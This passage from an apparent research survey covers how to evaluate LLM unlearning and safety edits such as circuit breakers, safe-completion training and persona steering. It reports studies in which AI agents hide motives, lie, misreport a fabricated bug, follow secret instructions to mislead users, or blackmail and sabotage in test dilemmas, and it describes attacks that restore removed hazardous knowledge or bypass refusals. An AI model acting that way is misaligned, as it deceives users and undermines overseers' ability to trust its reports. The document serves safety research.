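**Checking other abilities.** Feng and colleagues distinguish general performance from performance on questions close to the target, where unwanted damage is most likely. A single combined score can hide damage to either, and its ranking of methods can depend on which measures it includes. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison on the OpenUnlearning benchmark in which the GradDiff method strongly suppressed the target but scored badly on privacy. Leaving privacy out of the combined score reversed the ranking in GradDiff's favour.

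**Looking for hidden copies.** *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes an attack on unlearned models that removed certain directions from their activations. Without changing any weights, the attack restored accuracy on questions about dangerous biology to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. This is strong evidence that unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge. The same survey reports that between 0.9 and 2.4 percent of the weights accounted for the whole effect of unlearning.

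A recovery test needs a clean starting point for each attack, as well as a control model that never had the knowledge. Xu and colleagues recommend using a fresh copy of the edited model each time, and doing the same with the comparison model. Otherwise one attack can change the result of the next.

A chatbot may also keep copies of information outside its weights. Xu and colleagues describe an attempt to remove 100 items from a medical system's searchable memory. Searches no longer found any of them, but the model still answered 73 percent of the related questions correctly. Some of those answers may have come from general medical knowledge, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the deleted items remains, but it does show that a model can still answer questions about an item after searches stop finding it. In another study, deleting the original conversation records left some secrets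 recoverable from automatic summaries.

**Using a reference model.** Retraining involves chance, so two models trained on the same data will give somewhat different answers. Strictly, the evaluator should compare the edited model with the range of models that retraining could produce, which adds computation to a test that already needs a lot of it. For a memory store, Xu and colleagues suggest creating the reference by replaying the system's history without the deleted event, which takes less computation.

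### Erasing and replacing with two controls

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used paired erase and replace tests to study how language models explain their answers. The experiment added a hint to multiple-choice questions, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models explained their answers, they mentioned the hint in 0.4 to 6.4 percent of cases. A model might still use the hint when writing an explanation that doesn't mention it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for the hint's effect in the activations.

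The method first calculates a direction $v$ that leads from the activation for one hinted option, say B, towards the activation for another, say C. The erase test sets the component along that direction to zero, and the replace test gives it the value it has when the hint names C. Both edits change one layer at the last token before the model's answer. The evaluator then measures how the next-word probabilities change at the point where the explanation begins:

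$$\Delta = \frac{\langle p^* - p,\; u \rangle}{\langle p_C - p,\; u \rangle}$$

Here $p$ is the original set of probabilities, $p^*$ is the set after the edit, and $p_C$ is the set when the prompt's hint names C. The list $u$ records how changing the hint changes the logarithm of each probability. A score of 1 means the edit had as much effect as changing the hint, and 0 means it had no effect in the direction of $u$.

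Eftekharizadeh compared each edit with two controls. One was a random direction that matched the overall spread of the activations. The other came from the same calculation as the real direction, but with scrambled labels for the option named in each hint. The scrambled-label direction is the stricter control because it also captures effects that the calculation produces without the correct labels.

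To pass, the real edit needed a detectable effect, and the control's effect had to be close to zero and reliably less than half as large as the real edit's. The table gives the main result for each model.

| Model | Effect as a share of changing the hint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None detected | Failed |
| Qwen3-8B | About 0.01% (replace) | Failed, with a negligible effect |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% (erase) | Failed, because the scrambled direction produced 61 to 76% of the same effect |
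| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.05% (replace) | Passed, but the edit was about 3 and 12 times as large as the two controls |

In the 3B Llama, the real direction clearly beat the random one in all three repetitions, so an evaluator with only that control would have accepted the result. But the scrambled direction worked nearly as well as the real one. A difference in size doesn't explain this, because both changed the activations by about as much. The scrambled control doesn't isolate the hint perfectly, since scrambling also changed which pairs of options the calculation compared.

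The 1B Llama, which Eftekharizadeh added later, passed only the replace test, and its larger edits could easily be the reason. Erasing the hint had seemed to work in this model on an earlier sample, with a score of 0.0018, but the score on the final test questions was −0.0006. Settling the method before looking at the final questions kept the earlier result from becoming the conclusion.

Copying whole activations needed a similar control. In one experiment, copying activations from a run with the original hint changed the explanation's probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale, and copying from a run with a different hint changed them by 0.189. Almost all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which hint that run used.

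An evaluator of concept swaps could apply the same idea by inserting a concept unrelated to either answer with the same method. If this pushed out the old answer just as often, the evaluator could learn little about the intended concept from the loss of the old answer. Gong and colleagues found much larger effects, which are unlikely to disappear under such a control, but their random directions don't test this.

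Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test as "not established" rather than as proof that the explanation ignores the hint. This caution is reasonable, especially because the hint stays in the prompt, where the model can read it again while writing the explanation, even after an edit has erased it at one token. The small effects therefore don't show that the hint has little influence on the explanation.

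### Levels of evidence

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* matches each of its three levels of forgetting to a kind of attacker. *Behavioural suppression* protects against an attacker who asks ordinary questions. *Representation-level attenuation*, which weakens the content inside the model, makes recovery harder for an attacker who knows how the developer edited the model and can train it further. *True forgetting* means that the edited model matches one trained without the data, and the survey describes it as the only real protection against an attacker with full access to the weights. None of the methods it reviews reaches that level.

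The required level depends on the danger. According to the survey, suppression is enough to stop a chatbot from reproducing copyrighted text, private data requires attenuation, and hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. Even true forgetting may not be enough, because someone with the weights can train the model on the dangerous texts again.

Xu and colleagues use six kinds of evidence instead of three levels:

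| Evidence | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | How much influence the target still has |
| Specificity | Whether unrelated information stayed the same |
| Utility | Whether the model still does its other tasks |
| Robustness | Whether attacks recover the target |
| Persistence | Whether the target returns after later updates |
| Completeness | Whether the tests cover every required part of the system |

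They recommend reporting all six separately instead of averaging them, so that a good result on one can't hide a failure on another. A pass applies only to the conditions and times that the evaluator tested. Feng and colleagues group the evidence more simply, into suppression of the target, preservation of other behaviour, and cost.

These standards suit removal better than replacement. None of them separately scores whether the intended answer appeared, so the most important difference between X and Y could go unrecorded. Xu and colleagues list a benchmark, WPU, that checks whether an edited model invents facts about a person. That would catch some substitutions, but a developer who wants a replacement still needs to measure whether the model gives the intended answer.

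Frank proposes four levels for claims about what happens inside a model. The lowest is that a probe can separate two groups of examples, which is very weak evidence. Frank's probes separated political questions from others perfectly, but they also did so after Frank shuffled the labels at random. With 48 examples and about 4,000 dimensions, a probe can fit almost any labels. On examples left out of the training, probes trained on shuffled labels were only about 50 percent accurate, while probes trained on the true labels were 73 to 100 percent accurate. When Frank left out whole topics, probes trained on the true labels were still 94 to 100 percent accurate at each model's best layer.

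Frank's next level is therefore success on new topics. The level above that is edits that change behaviour, and the top level is a close look at how the edited model fails. Even after a successful edit, Jiang's check, which uses a newly trained probe, is still needed because the model may still store the concept elsewhere.

### What "I don't know" can mean

Replies are hardest to sort when the model says "I don't know." The model may lack the information (honest ignorance), it may have learned to give this reply to a certain kind of question whether or not it knows the answer (trained refusal), or it may have the information and withhold it while claiming ignorance (concealment). These categories can overlap, since a model trained to say "I don't know" about something it does know is also misleading the user.

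Che and Li distinguish explicit refusals, expressions of uncertainty, claims of inability and objections to the question, but their main results count all four as declining to answer. Their AI judge agreed well with two human raters on whether a model had declined, with a balanced accuracy of 0.94 on 574 replies. But agreement on how to classify a reply doesn't establish why the model declined.

Changing the question can sometimes rule out the possibility that a model lacks the information to answer. Frank found that GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 political questions in English but refused 18.8 percent of a similar set in Chinese, including questions about Tiananmen. The model evidently had information that it didn't give in Chinese.

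Another useful test is to remove the model's refusal to answer. If the model then gives accurate details it could hardly have guessed, as Ko's edited Qwen did about the events of 1989, it already had the information. If it invents an event instead, as Frank's Qwen3-8B did, the test doesn't show whether it had the information. Honesty training, which Casademunt and colleagues used to bring out censored facts, can then help, though it takes more work.

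The comparison with authors the model has never seen works for replies as well as for activations. If the model's confidence or wording clearly differs between forgotten and unseen authors, the edit probably left a trace. But a close match doesn't rule out concealment, since a model could learn to reply as if it lacked the knowledge.

Some replies don't fit any of these categories well. When Ko asked two versions of the model Bolt in Chinese whether they supported independence for Taiwan, 8 of 12 answers said only that the model was trained by researchers at NVIDIA. This is coherent and presumably true, but it doesn't answer the question. In the four-way scheme it would count as "another answer", together with confident inventions.

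People also disagree about which replies avoid the question. Two raters sorted 128 Chinese answers for Frank and agreed perfectly on which were refusals, but their agreement on evasions was only 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An evaluator should therefore report evasions as a separate group, and count them as forgetting only if other tests support it.

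## Safety measures meant to redirect behaviour

An evasive answer is harmless when a user asks how to make a virus more infectious, but it can be dangerous when a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Almost any reply to the first question is acceptable if it leaves out the instructions, so the model can fall back on a refusal or even garbled text. The second question has few acceptable answers, so stopping the model from giving bad advice helps only if it then gives good advice instead.

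A model that no longer lies can still mislead people by leaving things out, and it can still repeat mistakes it learned in training.

### Fewer lies without more truth

*Trilemma* (2026) describes AI agents that helped decide who would work on which task and often hid the real reason for their choice. When one participant pressed for that reason, 30 percent of the agents made false claims. When nobody pressed, 13 percent did, but the share that steered the decision without naming their motive rose from 41 to 52 percent. In both versions, about a quarter of the agents deceived nobody. The researchers changed a prompt and did not edit the model, but the result shows that false statements can become less common while deception stays as common as before.

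Honesty and accuracy are also separate. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), researchers weakened or strengthened features linked to deception in Llama 3.3 70B. The average truthfulness score was much higher with the features weakened (0.44) than with them strengthened (0.20), but 0.44 is still far from reliable.

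Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, subtracted a deception direction from Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt contained a true fact. When the prompt told the model to invent a falsehood about that fact, the subtraction lowered the average fabrication score, which an AI judge assigned on a scale from 0 to 100, from 92.8 to 6.9. When the prompt told the model to leave the fact out, the omission score fell from 80.2 to 14.3.

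This doesn't show that removing deception is enough, because the operation also added honesty. The direction was the difference between average activations for deceptive and honest examples, so subtracting it shifted activations from deceptive toward honest, like the shift from one class to the other in attribute erasure. The prompt also contained the true fact, so the model could report it without already knowing it. When the model fabricated without being instructed to, the direction from instructed fabrication turned 97 percent of those answers into ones the judge no longer counted as deceptive. Random directions did so for 35 percent, so most of the effect was specific, though the number of cases was small.

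Steering a model toward honesty can also do harm. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) added an honesty direction to agents that a classifier had flagged as likely to deceive. Honest outcomes rose from 50.0 to 71.6 percent, but 13 of the 48 runs that had been honest without the edit were no longer honest with it.

### Repairing a model that gives bad medical advice

In a small exploratory experiment in 2026, a researcher compared deleting bad behaviour with copying in good behaviour. The researcher used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that others had fine-tuned to give harmful medical advice, and also had access to the original model.

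For the deletion, the researcher ran medical prompts through the healthy and damaged models, took the difference between their average activations, and removed that direction from the damaged model. Safe answers rose from 1 to 6 out of 15, and unsafe ones fell from 12 to 5. The healthy model gave 14 safe answers and no unsafe ones. With so few questions, the true rate of safe answers after the deletion could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 64 percent.

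The copying method builds on research into *function vectors*. That research copied the output of attention heads from a prompt that demonstrated a task into an unrelated prompt, and the model then performed the task. The repair ran both models on the same question and replaced the output of selected heads in the damaged model with the output of the same heads in the healthy one.

To choose the heads, the researcher divided the model into 1,008 parts and tested the 200 that fine-tuning had changed most. The search combined the parts that helped most, rejecting any that lowered the score on science questions too much, and ended with 17 attention heads. The table shows how an AI judge rated answers to 36 new questions without being told which version produced them.

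| Version of the model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Damaged, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Damaged, direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Damaged, 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Damaged, three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Damaged, safety instruction in the prompt | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Copying left one unsafe answer out of 36, the same as the healthy model, while deletion left 18. Even putting three good examples in the prompt worked better than deletion, and it required no access to the model's activations.

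Both repairs worked on one narrow kind of damage, and the researcher ran the experiment with a single random seed. The copying also raised the model's scores on unrelated science questions, so part of its effect may be to make correct answers more likely in general. On a damaged Llama model, the copying first appeared to fail, but after the researcher adjusted one setting, safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30.

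More basically, copying needs a healthy model to answer the same question at the same time. Swapping whole activations between the Canadian and Australian flags had a similar requirement. The researcher suspects that fine-tuning outweighed the good behaviour without removing it, so a few changes could restore it. If so, the result offers little guidance for creating behaviour that no available model has.

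In a related experiment, the researcher weakened three traits in a chat model at once: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), agreeableness and conscientiousness. On two-choice questions, the model then chose the psychopathic answer 35 percent of the time, up from 9 percent, and the narcissistic answer 36 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. Some of this increase may be due to general damage to the model, because accuracy on the control questions fell by 7 points. Tests of only the three target traits would not have shown that less pleasant traits had replaced them.

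### What a circuit breaker outputs

An influential safety method from 2024 left the successor open on purpose. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that the activations behind a harmful answer no longer resembled the originals. Let $h_0$ be the original activation for a harmful text and $h$ the activation in the model under training. The method minimises

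$$\max(0, \cos(h, h_0))$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two activations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If $h_0$ is (3, 4), then (4, −3) and (−4, 3) both give a loss of zero, as does anything pointing further away. The formula doesn't choose between them. A second term keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values.

Zou and colleagues describe redirecting harmful representations towards "incoherent or refusal representations", so someone who gets past the model's first refusal should receive broken text or another refusal. They say a developer could instead target the refusal direction or the token that ends a reply, but leave this for later work.

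The method worked well at withholding dangerous instructions. Llama-3-8B's average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent across ten tests, nine of which were attacks. One attack writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, and its success rate fell from 84.9 to 3.3 percent. Scores on general chat tasks hardly changed, but the model refused 6.2 percent of ordinary requests, up from 2.2 percent.

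The researchers also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a small classifier to monitor its activations. When the classifier detected harm, ordinary software stopped the reply and displayed a refusal message. Over five tests, the rate of compliance with harmful requests averaged 6.8 percent with the better version of this classifier and 3.1 percent with circuit breakers. The classifier let more attacks through, but it gave the developer full control over what the user saw in place of a harmful reply.

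Zou and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers could also reduce dishonesty or power-seeking if developers changed the training examples. They didn't test this, and the method's success with dangerous instructions is weak evidence for it. Garbled text is a fine response to a request for a bomb recipe, but if a manager asks an AI agent whether a safety test passed, garbled text prevents a lie without telling the manager the result.

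### Rewarding a safe and useful answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do something more useful than refuse. Earlier training had taught models to judge whether a request was harmful and then either answer fully or decline, which made their responses depend too much on wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave detailed figures for igniting a firework compound remotely when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

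The newer method, *safe-completion* training, scores the reply instead of the request. One score, $s$, measures safety and another, $h$, measures helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A reply counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers a good alternative. The table illustrates this with invented scores for a request about the firework compound.

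| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A refusal that suggests a licensed professional | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| General safety advice without the figures | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A reward for safety alone would be the same for the last three replies. Multiplying the scores gives the most useful safe reply the highest reward. Before this stage, the model also learned from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, limited general guidance, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. The model can therefore still refuse requests that have no safe answer.

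Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and tested both on about 9,000 real prompts. Safe-completion training made replies safer when a request could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, and left overall safety about the same for clearly harmless or malicious requests. On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe replies rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

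Part of that rise comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score. Human reviewers are a better check. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, they rated 90 percent of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal model's more helpful in 30 percent.

For malicious requests about illegal activity, however, the new model gave unsafe replies slightly more often than the refusal model, although Yuan and colleagues think these failures were less severe. A model that tries to give partial help has more opportunities to reveal too much. The training isn't erasure, because the reward depends only on the reply and doesn't require the model to lose dangerous knowledge.

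*ALTSTEER* (2026) uses activation steering for a similar goal. It tries to add explanations and constructive alternatives to the model's refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Subtracting a trait or preventing it

Developers sometimes want to change a model's character traits, such as a tendency to flatter users. In 2025, researchers introduced *persona vectors* for this purpose. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in replies that show a trait and in replies that don't. A developer can subtract this vector from the trained model's activations while it runs.

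The alternative is preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose the training data has a flattery level of 5 and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training raises the model's own level towards 5. If the developer adds 6 through steering, the total is 7, so training pushes the model's own level down towards −1. When the developer removes the added 6, the model flatters less than it did at the start.

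In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B. After they fine-tuned the model on strongly malicious answers, its "evil" score was 91.7 out of 100, compared with 33.3 when they used preventative steering. Adding a random vector of the same length left 98 percent of the trait in place, so the protection depends on the vector's direction. Steering still gave some protection when they blocked the reversal, so the reversal can't be the whole explanation.

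The protection also interfered with harmless learning. When the malicious training answers were all in capital letters, an unprotected model wrote 99.4 percent of its text in capitals, while the protected one wrote 50.8 percent. Stronger steering blocked the malice almost completely but also blocked the capitals. The method can't always separate an unwanted trait from whatever else the model learns from the same examples.

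One test compares the two approaches fairly directly. Researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 recent facts, which also made it more likely to invent things. They then set the strength of each method so that the model invented things as often as it had before learning the facts.

| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Subtraction after training | 37% |
| Steering during training | 79% |

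Subtraction and steering during training both suppressed the model's tendency to make things up. Subtraction also made the model lose most of what it had just learned, while steering did much less damage.

Later results are less encouraging. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested flattery and making things up in three models. Fine-tuning raised the traits to between 89 and 100 percent, and the strongest preventative steering still left them at 28 to 95 percent. Subtraction brought them below 6 percent, but Tang and colleagues applied it to the original models, where the traits were much weaker to begin with. In one case, it also made the text largely incoherent.

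Preventative steering also changed refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering against invention cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3 to 4.4 percent, while the tendency to invent fell only to 77.3 percent. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and the steering restored them. In Llama, steering against flattery raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the increase in Llama may be noise.

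Neither method specifies a better character for the model to acquire. Preventative steering protects the behaviour the model had before fine-tuning, so its value depends on that behaviour being good.

### Training a model to explain what matters

Gurnee and colleagues tried to improve a model's behaviour without showing it examples of the behaviour they wanted. Their experiment, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built on the finding that concepts a model is ready to talk about also guide its unspoken reasoning. If so, teaching a model to talk about honesty in a situation should make it act more honestly there, even when nobody asks it about honesty.

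The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each of 10,000 tasks, stopped it partway, and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The target answer was a short reflection that applied principles from Anthropic's *constitution*, its written account of how Claude should behave. They trained only on these reflections. In later tests, they did not interrupt the model or ask it to reflect.

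One test used 27 records of an AI agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. The model had to write a progress report, which scored 0 for openly admitting this and 1 for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

The second test is particularly useful for telling suppression from replacement. In 100 role-plays, the model had secret instructions to mislead a user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Following the instructions scored 1, neither following nor revealing them scored 0.5, and refusing and telling the user about them scored 0. A model that had only stopped deceiving would therefore average 0.5. After the training, Claude's average fell from 0.38 to 0.05, almost entirely because it told users about the secret instructions more often.

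The researchers then removed directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" from the activations. In the bug test, the trained model's score returned to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. This is good evidence that the training worked by installing these concepts. In the role-plays, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement. It raised the trained model's score to 0.23 and the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

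A small follow-up by other researchers shows how installed behaviour can go wrong. They had trained Qwen3-8B to agree with users about arithmetic, and it accepted 52 percent of wrong answers. Reflection training cut this to 2 percent, but the model then disputed 54 percent of *correct* answers, compared with 13 percent for the original model. It had partly learned to disagree, which a test containing only wrong answers cannot distinguish from honesty.

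In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on examples of good behaviour with training on examples that also explained it. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so in 22 percent of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model didn't misbehave lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

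In a different set of examples, a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these examples worked at least as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. Because the advice looked so unlike the test, its success is better evidence that the model had learned something general.

### The case for only stopping a behaviour

A developer can suppress an output without deciding what should replace it. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't explain how to make nerve gas, but a replacement position can be contentious. Ko's system prompt about Taiwan, for example, installed one that the Chinese government rejects. Zou and colleagues add the practical argument that their method has to cover only a well-defined set of harmful outputs, not every prompt that might produce one.

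Suppression can also be easier to check. An evaluator can search replies for dangerous details without knowing what a perfect reply would contain, while judging medical advice takes medical knowledge. This advantage applies only to checking what users see, not what the model still stores.

Teaching a model new behaviour can also teach it mistakes, as happened with the model that disputed correct arithmetic. The quality of the replacement therefore matters a great deal. In the experiments with advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. The rate of misbehaviour was about 1 percent with this step and 19 percent without it. Such training makes the model depend on one company's account of good conduct, including any errors in it.

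These reasons support using suppression for outputs that nobody should receive, preferably with a clear message to the user, but they are much weaker for advice and honesty. Removing a direction from the medical model left half its answers unsafe, and teaching Claude only to avoid misconduct barely helped. To improve advice and honesty, developers have to supply the better behaviour and test for it directly, including both questions where the model should agree with the user and questions where it shouldn't.

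The claim that methods like these will make a model behave well in general is still an inference. The medical repair addressed one narrow fault, and reflection training was evaluated on two tests with 127 scenarios in total. Such scores can also overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere. After training on dilemmas similar to the tests, Anthropic's released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in them. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had never trained on those dilemmas.
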